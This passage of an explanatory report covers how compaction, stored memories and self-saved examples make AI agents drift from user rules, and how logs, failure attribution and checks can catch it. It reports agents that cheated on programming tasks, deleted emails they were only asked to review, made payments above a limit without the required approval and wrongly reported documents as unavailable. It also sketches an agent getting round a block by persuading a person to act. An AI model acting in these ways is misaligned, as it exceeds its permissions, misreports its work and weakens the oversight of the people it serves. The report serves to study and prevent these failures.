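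Summaries probably omit prohibitions because a model writes them to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. Ying and colleagues point out that progress is naturally described in positive terms, so a summary can seem complete even when every prohibition is missing. Salle and colleagues add that goals leave traces outside the summary. A coding agent that loses track of which feature it was building can look at its half-finished files, but an untouched file doesn't show that the user told the agent to leave it alone. Similarly, an unpaid invoice in the inbox shows that a payment is due, but nothing there shows that the assistant must ask the bookkeeper first.

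Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the results for process instructions support it. Summaries lost instructions such as "Pause for review between phases" almost as often as they lost prohibitions, and neither kind can be inferred from the finished product.

In another experiment by Salle and colleagues, summaries lost rules even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The programming task had three anti-cheating rules. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Some of the increase may instead come from differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often, so it probably wrote many of the late summaries, and it also lost the most rules (2.7 of 3 per summary, against 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6).

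The experiment also shows that agents break rules for other reasons. The agents that cheated on the programming tasks started doing so before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context.

Estimates of the loss vary widely. In the real coding sessions, 81% of all instructions survived one compaction. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations and found that 17% survived on average. No summarising method they tested kept more than 28.6% of the rules that occurred naturally in software projects, so artificial insertion doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. The choice of model may explain more of it, because they mostly tested smaller open models, while the coding sessions came from users of Claude Code.

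### Putting the rule back

If compaction deletes a rule, the harness can add it back. Chen had the harness store each rule separately and insert it word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, and the method added about 47 tokens per compaction. The agents did not become overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, such as a purchase below the limit, compared with 90% when they had the rule in the uncompacted text.

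Restoring the rule worked less well in the inbox experiment, where it reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. The models and tasks differ, but errors in the summary may also have contributed. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary gave the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Restoring the rule doesn't correct that false goal. A harness could guard against this by restoring the original request along with the rule.

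To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message and copies any lasting rule into a register, which the harness attaches to every summary. The register captured 90% to 95% of the rules. When agents had to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, they chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the register, compared with about 54% with the summary alone, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The method can't preserve a rule that nobody has stated, such as an unwritten custom that everyone at the firm follows.

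### Personal habits in professional tool calls

An agent's stored memories can also lead it to make mistakes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studmies memories of a user's private habits that affect unrelated work. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user skims novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

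The 105 scenarios cover five traits, such as impatience and thrift, in seven professional fields. The agent runs each scenario without memories, with neutral memories of everyday life, and with memories that reveal the trait. Each tool has some parameters for which a wrong value would do harm. A program counts the share of these that change from their no-memory value to a worse one. If r_b is this share with the trait memories and r_n the share with neutral ones, the measure of drift is

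Δ = r_b − r_n

Suppose a payment tool has four such parameters. If the trait memories worsen two of them and the neutral memories worsen none, Δ is 0.5. Subtracting r_n removes changes that any memory would cause, along with some chance variation. Across eight models, r_n ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 and r_b from 0.38 to 0.83.

Dabas and colleagues designed the scenarios as worst cases. A model rewrote each one over four attempts to increase drift in GPT-5.2, and the memories often shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove the shared words, Δ fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. More than half of the effect for GPT-5.4 therefore depended on memories that matched the task's wording.

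The effect also appeared with three common memory systems, which often stored a habit as a general preference and left out the setting it came from. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the trait memories shifted the network's activity in the same direction as an explicit order to show that trait in every tool call. A memory such as "skims novels" seems to affect the model much like an instruction to be quick. When Dabas and colleagues pushed the activity in the opposite direction, the correct value returned in 49 of 66 cases.

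To test whether real tools are susceptible to this kind of drift, the researchers used a model to scan the descriptions of 6,062 tools on 288 MCP servers. It flagged 608 (10%). They then randomly chose 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools and tried to produce drift in copies of them. They succeeded with 42 flagged tools and 3 unflagged ones. With one flagged tool, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a new code project for regulated health data public instead of private.

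The scanner is good at finding risky tools, but the tools it doesn't flag aren't necessarily safe. If the two samples are representative, about 510 flagged tools and 330 unflagged ones are susceptible, so the scan missed roughly two in five susceptible tools. The estimate for the unflagged tools is very rough because it is based on three cases.

Prompting GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its r_b from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral memories.

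### Agents that copy their own past work

Some agents save completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a saved one, the more the agent's output resembled the saved output. They call this experience following. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so resemblance alone doesn't prove copying. Their experiment with a driving agent, which predicts a car's path, provides better evidence. When they replaced the agent's own saved outputs with correct ones but had it retrieve the same examples, it immediately did better. The errors in its memory had been causing new errors, which the agent would then save too.

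Xiong and colleagues compared several saving policies for this agent and two others, one that writes code to answer questions about health records and one that identifies attacks on a computer network. Most tests used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model. The figures are success rates:

| What the agent kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the examples it started with | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
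| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus examples that had led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Saving every example was worse than saving none for two of the agents and no better for the third. Saving selectively helped, especially with a reliable check. Deleting bad examples helped further, but only when the agent could reliably recognise them. When a model judge controlled both saving and deletion, deletion lowered the success rate on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge also removed useful examples.

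The check against the correct answer stands in for a careful human reviewer. An invoice firm has no answer key, so its bookkeeper would have to review payments before the assistant saved them as examples. Without a review, the assistant could save an €8,000 payment as a success even though it had skipped approval. The assistant would then retrieve that payment as an example to follow when it handled the next large invoice.

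### Telling drift from adaptation

A firm gives its assistant a memory so that its behaviour will change, and some of the changes are welcome. Drift and adaptation can look exactly the same in the payment records:

| What is in memory | What the assistant does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper raised the limit to €10,000 | Pays €8,000 without asking | Adaptation |
| A summary that has lost the €5,000 limit | Pays €8,000 without asking | Drift |
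| The bookkeeper likes short emails | Sends her shorter emails | Adaptation |
| The bookkeeper likes short emails | Omits invoice numbers from payment records | Drift |
| An earlier payment that skipped approval | Skips approval again | Drift |

The difference is whether someone with the authority to change how the assistant handles a task did so for that kind of task, and whether the change still applies. To check, the firm can first have a program rerun the task several times with the suspected memory, without it, and with a neutral memory in its place. The neutral memory is needed because even neutral memories changed some values in the tests by Dabas and colleagues. If the behaviour depends on the suspected memory, a person then has to judge whether that memory justifies it, which a program can't easily do.

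A memory's subject doesn't reliably show whether it is relevant to a task. A memory that a user follows Peter Singer's ethics implies that a meal planned for them should be vegetarian, though it sounds irrelevant to meal planning. Dabas and colleagues tested a filter that passes on only the memories it classifies as relevant. It removed every harmful memory from their own scenarios, where private life and work are unrelated. In 50 harder cases like the Singer one, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. Dabas and colleagues acknowledge that drift is often hard to distinguish from legitimate personalisation.

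Task scores can show whether a change in behaviour is an improvement only when someone knows the right answers. Xiong and colleagues sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three groups and ran one group after another, so that the kind of work changed abruptly. Agents that saved and deleted selectively mostly did nearly as well as in the original order. This counts as adaptation because the correct answers show that the new behaviour was right. By contrast, a firm that measured only how quickly invoices were paid would see an improvement even if the assistant had stopped asking for approval.

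The hardest cases involve habits that nobody has turned into a rule. If the bookkeeper has approved every invoice from one supplier for a year, she may be happy for the assistant to stop asking, or she may be checking each one carefully. The assistant can reasonably guess what tone she wants in an email, because a wrong guess does little harm. But the firm should require her explicit permission before the assistant spends money.

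### How often this happens in use

The researchers changed only the memory in these experiments, so the resulting differences in behavior can be attributed to it. They also arranged the conditions for failure, so the results don't show how often the failures occur in use. Chen set a tight word limit and always followed compaction with a forbidden request. Dabas and colleagues state that their test measures susceptibility, not prevalence.

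A rough calculation shows how much depends on those conditions. Suppose the harness compacts one session in five, and the summary loses the approval limit 37% of the time, the rate at which scope exclusions were lost in the coding sessions. Suppose also that an invoice above the limit arrives in one in 50 of the sessions where the limit was lost, and that the assistant pays it without asking 40% of the time, as Chen's agents did after losing a rule. The firm would see an unapproved payment in 0.2 × 0.37 × 0.02 × 0.4, or about 6 in 10,000 sessions. If large invoices arrived in half of the sessions where the limit was lost, the same assistant would make unapproved payments 25 times as often, in about 1.5% of all sessions. The firm would have to count in its own logs how often sessions are compacted and how often large invoices follow, since both depend on its work.

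## Studies of logs: reconstructing what an agent did and why

Explaining a single wrong payment from the firm's logs is much harder than counting compactions or large invoices in them, which is fairly easy. The experimenters in the previous sections could choose what to change and run the agent again, but this payment has already happened, and the log contains only what someone decided beforehand to record. The log does, however, cover the firm's real suppliers and mistakes, which no simulation does.

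### What a useful record holds

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with unusually complete records. A small program between the agents and the model copied every request and response. For each step, the record holds the full text the model received, its reply, and the name, inputs, result and status of any tool call. A separate part describes the system, including each agent's prompt and tools.

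The researchers then hid some of these fields from a model-based investigator, a program that searches the record and names the step where the run went wrong. It named the right step in 30% of cases with the full record, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the system description. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%.

An agent with lasting memory needs a few more fields. This is an invented record of session 3 of the invoice case, in which the assistant paid €8,000 to the supplier's old account without approval:

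| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model version, harness version 14, system prompt version 9 |
| Input | Invoice 2291 for €8,000 |
| Earlier memory writes | Entry 17, account ending 4410, from session 1; entry 31, account ending 7785, from session 2; the €5,000 rule, from session 1 |
| Retrieved items | Entry 17, version 1 |
| Permission in force | The bookkeeper approves payments above €5,000; the payment tool has no limit of its own |
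| Route | Payment tool, chosen by the model |
| Tool call | Pay €8,000 to the account ending 4410 |
| Result | Accepted, bank reference 5567 |
| New memory write | "Invoice 2291 paid" |

Suppose the harness had logged everything except the retrieved items. The log would show that the memory store held both account numbers and the approval rule, and that the assistant paid the old account without asking. It would not show whether the search returned only entry 17, or returned all three entries and the model ignored two of them. These two failures call for different repairs. If someone corrected entry 17 after the supplier complained, repeating the search today won't show which failure occurred, so the log has to identify the version that the model received.

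The version fields help when the firm compares this payment with an earlier, correct one. If memory and input were the same in both cases but the harness had changed from version 13 to 14, the update is the likely cause of the error.

### Where a memory came from

The bookkeeper can't tell from the text of entry 31 whether the new account belongs to the supplier or to a thief. To check, she needs the entry's provenance: the message it came from, the sender, the date and the model that wrote it. She also needs to know which later entries the harness made from it. If entry 31 came from a forged notice and has already gone into two summaries, deleting it leaves the thief's account number in both.

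Compaction makes this difficult because a model merges many messages into one paragraph. A harness can still record which messages went into each summary, even if it can't trace each sentence to a particular message. A program can then use those records to find every summary that might contain the forged number.

An action should have a similar link to the instruction that authorised it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work for different organisations and found final records that had lost this link. The paper concludes that the agents' communication protocol must track the link, because the agents don't reliably do so themselves.

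### Following an action into other systems

The payment also released a delivery, which the firm's log doesn't show. To connect the two, the harness could give the run an identifier and include it in the payment reference. If the supplier's order system stores that reference with the delivery, someone can trace the delivery back to entry 17. If any system along the way drops the identifier, the trace stops there, and they would have to match amounts and dates instead, which fails if the firm pays two invoices for €8,000 on the same day.

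Within their own software, firms usually trace an agent's actions with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. It divides a trace into spans, each covering one piece of work, such as a model call or a tool call. Shared identifiers let a program reassemble the spans. Honeycomb, which sells software for reading these records, requires a conversation identifier on every agent span to group the spans and traces of one conversation.

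OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists standard spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Recent versions also add conventions for MCP and a span for retrieval, according to Greptime (2026). None of the listed agent spans covers reading or writing memory, so a firm may have to define its own.

The conventions were still in development in May 2026, and the list may have changed since. Such changes can make logs harder to search. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, but OpenTelemetry's guidance is for existing software to keep using the older conventions by default, so a search for the new name can miss records from agents that still use the old one.

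### The decisive step

Most steps in a failed run are harmless, including some of the mistaken ones. To pick out the one that mattered, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined a decisive error. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged and adjust the later steps accordingly. If the run now succeeds, the original error at step t was decisive. If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts:

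t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Here τ is the original trajectory, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Three experts applied this definition to the Who&When collection, which has 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The work took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it received the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time, but its accuracy still averaged only 14.2%. Choosing a step at random would have averaged about 11.6%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

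A judge this poor can still be useful when its results are combined across many logs. In the runs of one carefully built system, all the methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure. A firm could use a count like this to decide which component needs an approval check, provided the judge's errors don't all favour the same component, but it couldn't use the judge to explain an individual payment.

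In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to find every error in a trace and name its type. Their annotators marked 841 errors in 148 OpenTelemetry traces of research and programming tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% for getting both the location and the type right. Some traces were too long for a model to read in one piece.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures but did not try to locate a decisive step. Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. A model then used MAST to label 1,642 traces. Repeated steps had a prevalence of 15.7%, and failure to recognise that the task was complete had a prevalence of 12.4%.

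The model's labels agreed fairly well with the experts' (kappa 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but it missed 23% of the failures the experts marked. Even so, the categories can help identify a repair. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. Giving the chief executive the final decision raised task success by 9.4%.

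### Newer investigators

Current models do much better on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on short logs, averaging nine steps, and long logs, averaging 29. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, SOAP, which computes a score for each step from a small model's internal activity instead of asking a model for an answer.

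| Study | Logs | Investigator | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Who&When, long | SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | Not given here | 34.5% |
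| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | Program that searches the full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |

Results on long logs have improved a lot. Zhang and colleagues' best result with GPT-4o was 12.3%, from a method that combined two ways of reading the log. A later method reached 21.8% with the same model in tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues. The ranking of the newest models means little, because their percentages match a test set of only 28 long logs, so Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 and the newer Opus 5 in 10. An investigator that is wrong about the step in six cases out of ten can help a person decide where to look first, but its findings alone aren't enough evidence for the firm to change its harness.

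One reason for the errors is that the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. The steps that followed were failed attempts to recover, and an investigator that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of those. SOAP gives each step a base score S for how much it resembles an error, then adds part of the scores of the later steps that drew on it:

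S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Bᵢ is the weighted average score of the later steps, with more weight on steps that attended more to step i. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much Bᵢ counts. A click that looks harmless can get a high score because later steps that relied on it went wrong. SOAP learns from failed runs without labels for the decisive step, but the researchers used some labelled runs to choose its settings, and a firm would need to provide labelled runs too.

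Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal activity of small open models. On short logs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14.3% of the time, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity found it 47.6% of the time. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples. They show that a model's output can leave out information present in its internal activity, so its written reasoning is also not a fully reliable record.

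Results also depend on how the investigator reads a trace. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge spans separately and combined the results with checks on the whole run. On TRAIL's programming traces, 86% of the spans this method flagged contained an annotated error, compared with 7% when GPT-5.4 read each trace whole. On the research traces, the figures were 82% and 29%. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks and were testing the company's own framework. The measure also doesn't penalise missed errors. About 29% of all TRAIL spans contain an error, so flagging spans at random would score about as well as GPT-5.4 did when it read the research traces whole.

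### When experts disagree about the cause

These accuracy figures are calculated as if each failure had one correct answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to judge every step of 289 logs independently, and the experts disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps because one expected the agents to start by searching the web and the other thought it was acceptable to start with code.

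According to In and colleagues, models only seemed bad at finding causes because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. Their own models, sampled several times, found many of the steps that experts had named. This explains part of the low scores, but allowing several answers also makes the task easier. A firm with time for one repair still has to choose a step, and the researchers sensibly suggest ranking the steps by how many experts blamed them and starting with those that every expert blamed.

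Definitions of the decisive step also differ. Suppose the invoice firm has a second agent that should compare each account number with the supplier's latest email, and it lets the old number through. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes the memory search the decisive error, because correcting it would have prevented the wrong payment. Chen and colleagues would choose the second agent's check, because the run was recoverable until then. The firm may want to repair both, since the search caused the error and the check was the last chance to stop it.

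Neither approach finds a cause that lies outside the log. The research tasks in these benchmarks are single tasks, while the invoice failure in session 3 began two sessions earlier, when the harness saved an account number without a date. An investigator that receives only session 3 will attribute the failure to something in that session. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error message, so someone must also notice the failure before it can be investigated.

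### Running the trace again

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment, so the obvious test is to run it. Chen and colleagues supplied a runnable copy of each system. Their investigator proposed a few suspect steps, restarted the run at each one, made a change and checked what happened. This took a good deal of extra work and raised step accuracy only modestly, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

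A rerun may not reproduce the original run even if the investigator changes nothing. The model chooses its words partly at random, and its provider may have replaced it since. Tools may return new values, and the memory store has new entries. The harness can play back the recorded tool results, but only until the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording.

Snapshots remove some of these differences. A snapshot of the memory store from the start of session 3, including its search index and settings, would let the firm repeat the search and see whether it returns entry 31. A snapshot of the environment state would restore the supplier records and permissions of that day. The rerun has to use a test copy of the payment tool, or it will pay the invoice again.

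Random variation remains, so the firm needs several reruns of each version. Suppose the assistant pays the old account in 70% of reruns whether or not it receives entry 31. If the firm ran each version once, it would see a wrong payment without the entry and a correct one with it 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, and might conclude that the entry had made the difference. With 20 reruns of each version, 14 wrong payments without the entry and one with it would be convincing evidence that it had.

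Reruns can also produce training data. The AgenTracer method trains a small model to find faults, using runs labelled through reruns and planted faults, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). The location of a planted fault is already known, as in the component tests described earlier, which saves a person 27 minutes of searching. The model may be worse at finding faults that nobody thought to plant.

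### What logging costs

Saving the model's full input at every step is wasteful because each input repeats most of the one before. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens. Saving each piece of text once and listing which pieces each step received takes 50,000 tokens plus the lists. At about four bytes per token, 10,000 such runs a month would need 51 gigabytes if full inputs are saved and about 2 if each piece is saved once. Either amount fits on an ordinary laptop, although frequent full snapshots of large databases would take much more space.

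Investigating the logs is likely to cost more than storing them. The method that combined two ways of reading Who&When's long logs used about 149,000 tokens per log and reached 12.3% accuracy. A firm could save money by investigating only payments and other actions that are hard to undo. It should still log every memory write, because it can't know in advance which entry a later payment will depend on.

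### Records that several companies hold

The firm's log shows a payment to the account ending 4410. The bank's log shows that the transfer went through, and the supplier's shows a delivery but no payment into its new account. All three logs are accurate, but an investigator needs all of them to explain the problem.

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and could contact the others only through messages. In an antitrust case, the lead agent reported that an expert's report and a data file were "not provided". Two other agents had them, but the lead agent had never asked for them. To tell this mistake from a lie, someone reading the final report would also need logs of what each agent could access and whom it contacted.

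The researchers also found cases where two parties filed conflicting records of the same matter. Some agents avoided this by comparing the exact terms with the other party before filing. A company could do the same with payment references, and agree in advance with its bank and suppliers that they will all preserve their logs when one of them reports an error. Otherwise the bank or a supplier may have deleted its logs by the time the company asks for them.

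### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

A log complete enough to show why an agent made a payment also contains names, emails and bank details. When someone has a right to have their data deleted, the copies in traces, summaries and snapshots must be deleted along with the data in the memory store.

As a compromise, the firm could keep personal data in a separate store and put only random reference numbers in the log. After deletion, the log would still show that the search returned version 1 of entry 17 and not entry 31, but it would no longer reveal the account numbers. The firm could still tell that the fault was in the search. Finding the fault would be harder if it depended on the deleted text, for instance if the model had confused two similar names.

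Separate storage also makes it easier to prove that nobody has altered the log. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that this is difficult to prove. A common method is to include in each log entry a checksum of the previous one, so that any later change, including deleting a name, breaks the chain. A name kept in a separate store can be deleted without breaking it.

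Under Article 12, the *EU AI Act* will require systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation in use. An assistant that pays supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

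Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless otherwise provided in other law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The minimum therefore doesn't automatically override a duty to delete. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the providers' systems.

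None of these duties applies yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Osborne Clarke, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

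The Act prescribes no log format or list of fields, so a log might comply without recording the retrieved items that the invoice case depends on. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough. If an auditor discovers the wrong payment at the end of the year, the log of the session in which the assistant saved the account number may already be gone.

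## Theory: where and when to intervene

The firm can use logs to find where a payment went wrong, but only after the money has left. To decide in advance where to intervene, it has to compare the possible points by what information a check there would have, what the check could still prevent and how much it would cost.

### Places and powers

| Place | What a check there can examine | Example from the invoice case |
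|---|---|---|
| On retrieved material | The entries or documents that a search returned | Warn the model that the store holds two account numbers for this supplier |
| At the route | The request and its proposed destination | Send invoices above €5,000 to the bookkeeper |
| Before an action | The complete tool call | Block a payment to an account that nobody has confirmed |
| Before a memory write | The new entry and its source | Ask the bookkeeper to phone the supplier before the harness saves a new number |
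| After an action | The result and the changed environment state | Undo the payment by asking the bank to recall it |
| Between sessions | The whole memory store and the recent logs | Stop all payments if stored account numbers disagree with the supplier records |

The last column also shows five levels of power. Warning adds information and lets the run continue. Asking pauses the run until a person answers. Blocking prevents one action but leaves the agent free to try another. Undoing reverses an action as far as possible. Stopping ends the run or takes a whole category of actions away from the agent.

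A stronger intervention, such as shutting an agent down, is not always safer. Shavit and colleagues give the example of someone shutting down an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. Shutting down an agent also requires stopping every sub-agent it has started. Blocking an action can fail too, because the agent could email someone and persuade them to take the action instead.

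According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, how much checking an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how easily they can be reversed, and what its design lets it do, such as keep memories across sessions. The firm has to put numbers on these factors to weigh them against the cost of checking.

### What one check is worth

Let p be the chance that a payment is harmful, L the loss if it goes through, and r the share of that loss that is still preventable when the check runs. The check catches a harmful payment with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is its false negative rate, so it saves p(1 − FNR)rL on average. With probability 1 − p the payment is harmless, but the check blocks it anyway at the false positive rate, FPR. If each false alarm costs F, false alarms cost (1 − p)FPR·F on average. Running the check costs c every time. The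 value of the check per payment is therefore

V = p(1 − FNR)rL − (1 − p)FPR·F − c

In this invented example, one payment in 1,000 is wrong and loses €20,000. An automatic check before each payment misses 20% of wrong payments and blocks 1% of correct ones. Each false alarm costs €5 of the bookkeeper's time, and each check costs €0.02. Out of 10,000 payments, ten are wrong, and the check catches eight of them, which saves €160,000. It also blocks about 100 correct payments, which costs €500, and running it costs €200. The net gain is about €159,300, or €15.93 per payment.

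If the same check runs the next day, when the firm can recover only 30% of the loss on average, it saves €48,000 instead of €160,000. The check still costs the same, so its value falls to €4.73 per payment.

Only the input r changed, and it captures both timing and reversibility. Before the payment, r is 1. Afterwards, it falls as the recipient moves the money. How fast r falls depends on the action. A wrong line in a draft report may be correctable for weeks, but nobody can reliably take back an email once someone has read it.

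Even a perfect check the next day would save only 30% of the expected loss. A check before the payment could miss 70% of the wrong payments and still save as much. Shavit and colleagues similarly conclude, without calculating the savings, that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

Delaying an action can keep r high. If the payment tool holds all payments until the evening, an afternoon check can still prevent the whole loss. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) builds such delays into the software that runs an agent's tools. The software holds irreversible actions until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive, and if the task fails, it tries to compensate for the reversible ones already carried out. This protection depends on someone having classified each action correctly.

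The earliest check isn't always the best one, because when the harness is about to save a new account number, nobody knows which payments will use it or how large they will be. But confirming the entry once protects every later payment to that supplier. The formula can undervalue late checks because it includes only the payment under review. If the next-day check leads someone to correct the memory, and this prevents a second wrong payment of €20,000 that nothing else would have caught, the check's value rises from €4.73 to €20.73.

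### The inputs that are hard to estimate

The firm can measure c and FPR in ordinary work because correct payments are plentiful. F is harder to measure because a false alarm can cause a late fee or make the bookkeeper less attentive to the next alarm.

The chance of harm, p, is hard to estimate because harm is rare. By the rule of three, even 3,000 test runs without harm only show that p is probably below 0.001. To estimate FNR, the firm needs realistic harmful payments to test the check on, and it will underestimate FNR if it counts only the errors it discovers. Estimates of r depend on how quickly the bank and the supplier respond, and the firm may have few past recalls to base them on.

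A rough estimate of p can still be good enough. If p is anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01, the automatic check before the payment is worth between €1.53 and €159.93, so the firm should use it. If the bookkeeper did the check instead, with the same error rates but €2 of her time per payment, it would be worth €13.95 at p = 0.001 but lose €0.45 at p = 0.0001, so the firm would need a better estimate of p to decide. The error rates in these examples are also placeholders until they are measured in trials of actual checks.

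A second identical check is worth less than the first, because fewer of the remaining payments are wrong. If the two checks make independent errors, the second is worth about €3.16 for each payment that passes the first. If it misses the same wrong payments as the first, it catches no additional errors and loses €0.07 per payment.

### Harm that only the sequence causes

With the figures above, checking a payment before it is made costs more than it saves if the payment is below about €87. But a thief who takes €80 at a time can steal €20,000 in 250 payments, none of which would justify a check.

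Approving every step doesn't solve this problem if the approver sees each step separately. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, imagines a record of 47 approvals that shows nothing about where the approved operations lead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls a violation cumulative if a check can recognise it only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. Suppose the assistant may read invoices, write reports and email reports to a consultant, but must not send out raw invoice data. If it copies invoice rows into a report and emails the report, it breaks the rule even though each step looks permissible. The approver needs to know where the report's contents came from, and highlighting the consultant's address doesn't help because the address is correct.

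Rules can take earlier steps into account. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), an agent that pays refunds must first list the past week's transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in that list. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes rules that forbid certain pairs of action types, such as reading customer data and emailing outsiders. These rules prevent every forbidden outcome if each one requires at least one forbidden pair, so the guarantee depends on a complete list of pairs. Repeated small payments are hard to cover, since a rule against a second payment would also stop ordinary work. The record of past actions also covers only one session, so an agent could save customer data to memory in one session and email it in the next.

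Limits on running totals are simpler:

| Limit | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | €10,000 a month to any new payee | Many small payments to a thief | One wrong payment of €8,000 |
| Scope | Three new outside recipients a week | Data going to more and more people | Misuse of a recipient already on the list |
| Deletions | A tenth of the memory store a week | Mass deletion | The loss of the €5,000 rule |

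A spending total is a fair measure of harm because every euro counts the same. A deletion total is a worse measure because losing one approval rule can do more damage than losing a thousand newsletters. The firm could improve it by counting only items without a backup and requiring approval to delete any rule. Scope limits restrict where harm can spread but give little indication of its size. All three limits need counters that persist across sessions, or they reset every time the agent starts.

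Agents that share a budget need a shared count of their spending. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a cap on each transfer with a budget that changes as agents spend it. If two assistants both see €6,000 left and each pays €5,000, they overspend by €4,000. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a method that handles this by reserving part of the budget before an action, then confirming or cancelling the reservation. The method refuses an otherwise permitted action if it would push the total across all agents over the budget.

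A budget can also limit expected harm. *CASEL* (2026) presents a ledger that adds up the estimated harm of every action that runs without an intervention. In the invoice example, an unchecked payment has an expected harm of 0.001 × €20,000 = €20, so a budget of €500 allows 25 unchecked payments, and every later payment needs a check. The total expected harm of the unchecked payments stays within the budget only if none of the estimates is too low, so it isn't enough for the estimates to be right on average.

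### What undoing can repair

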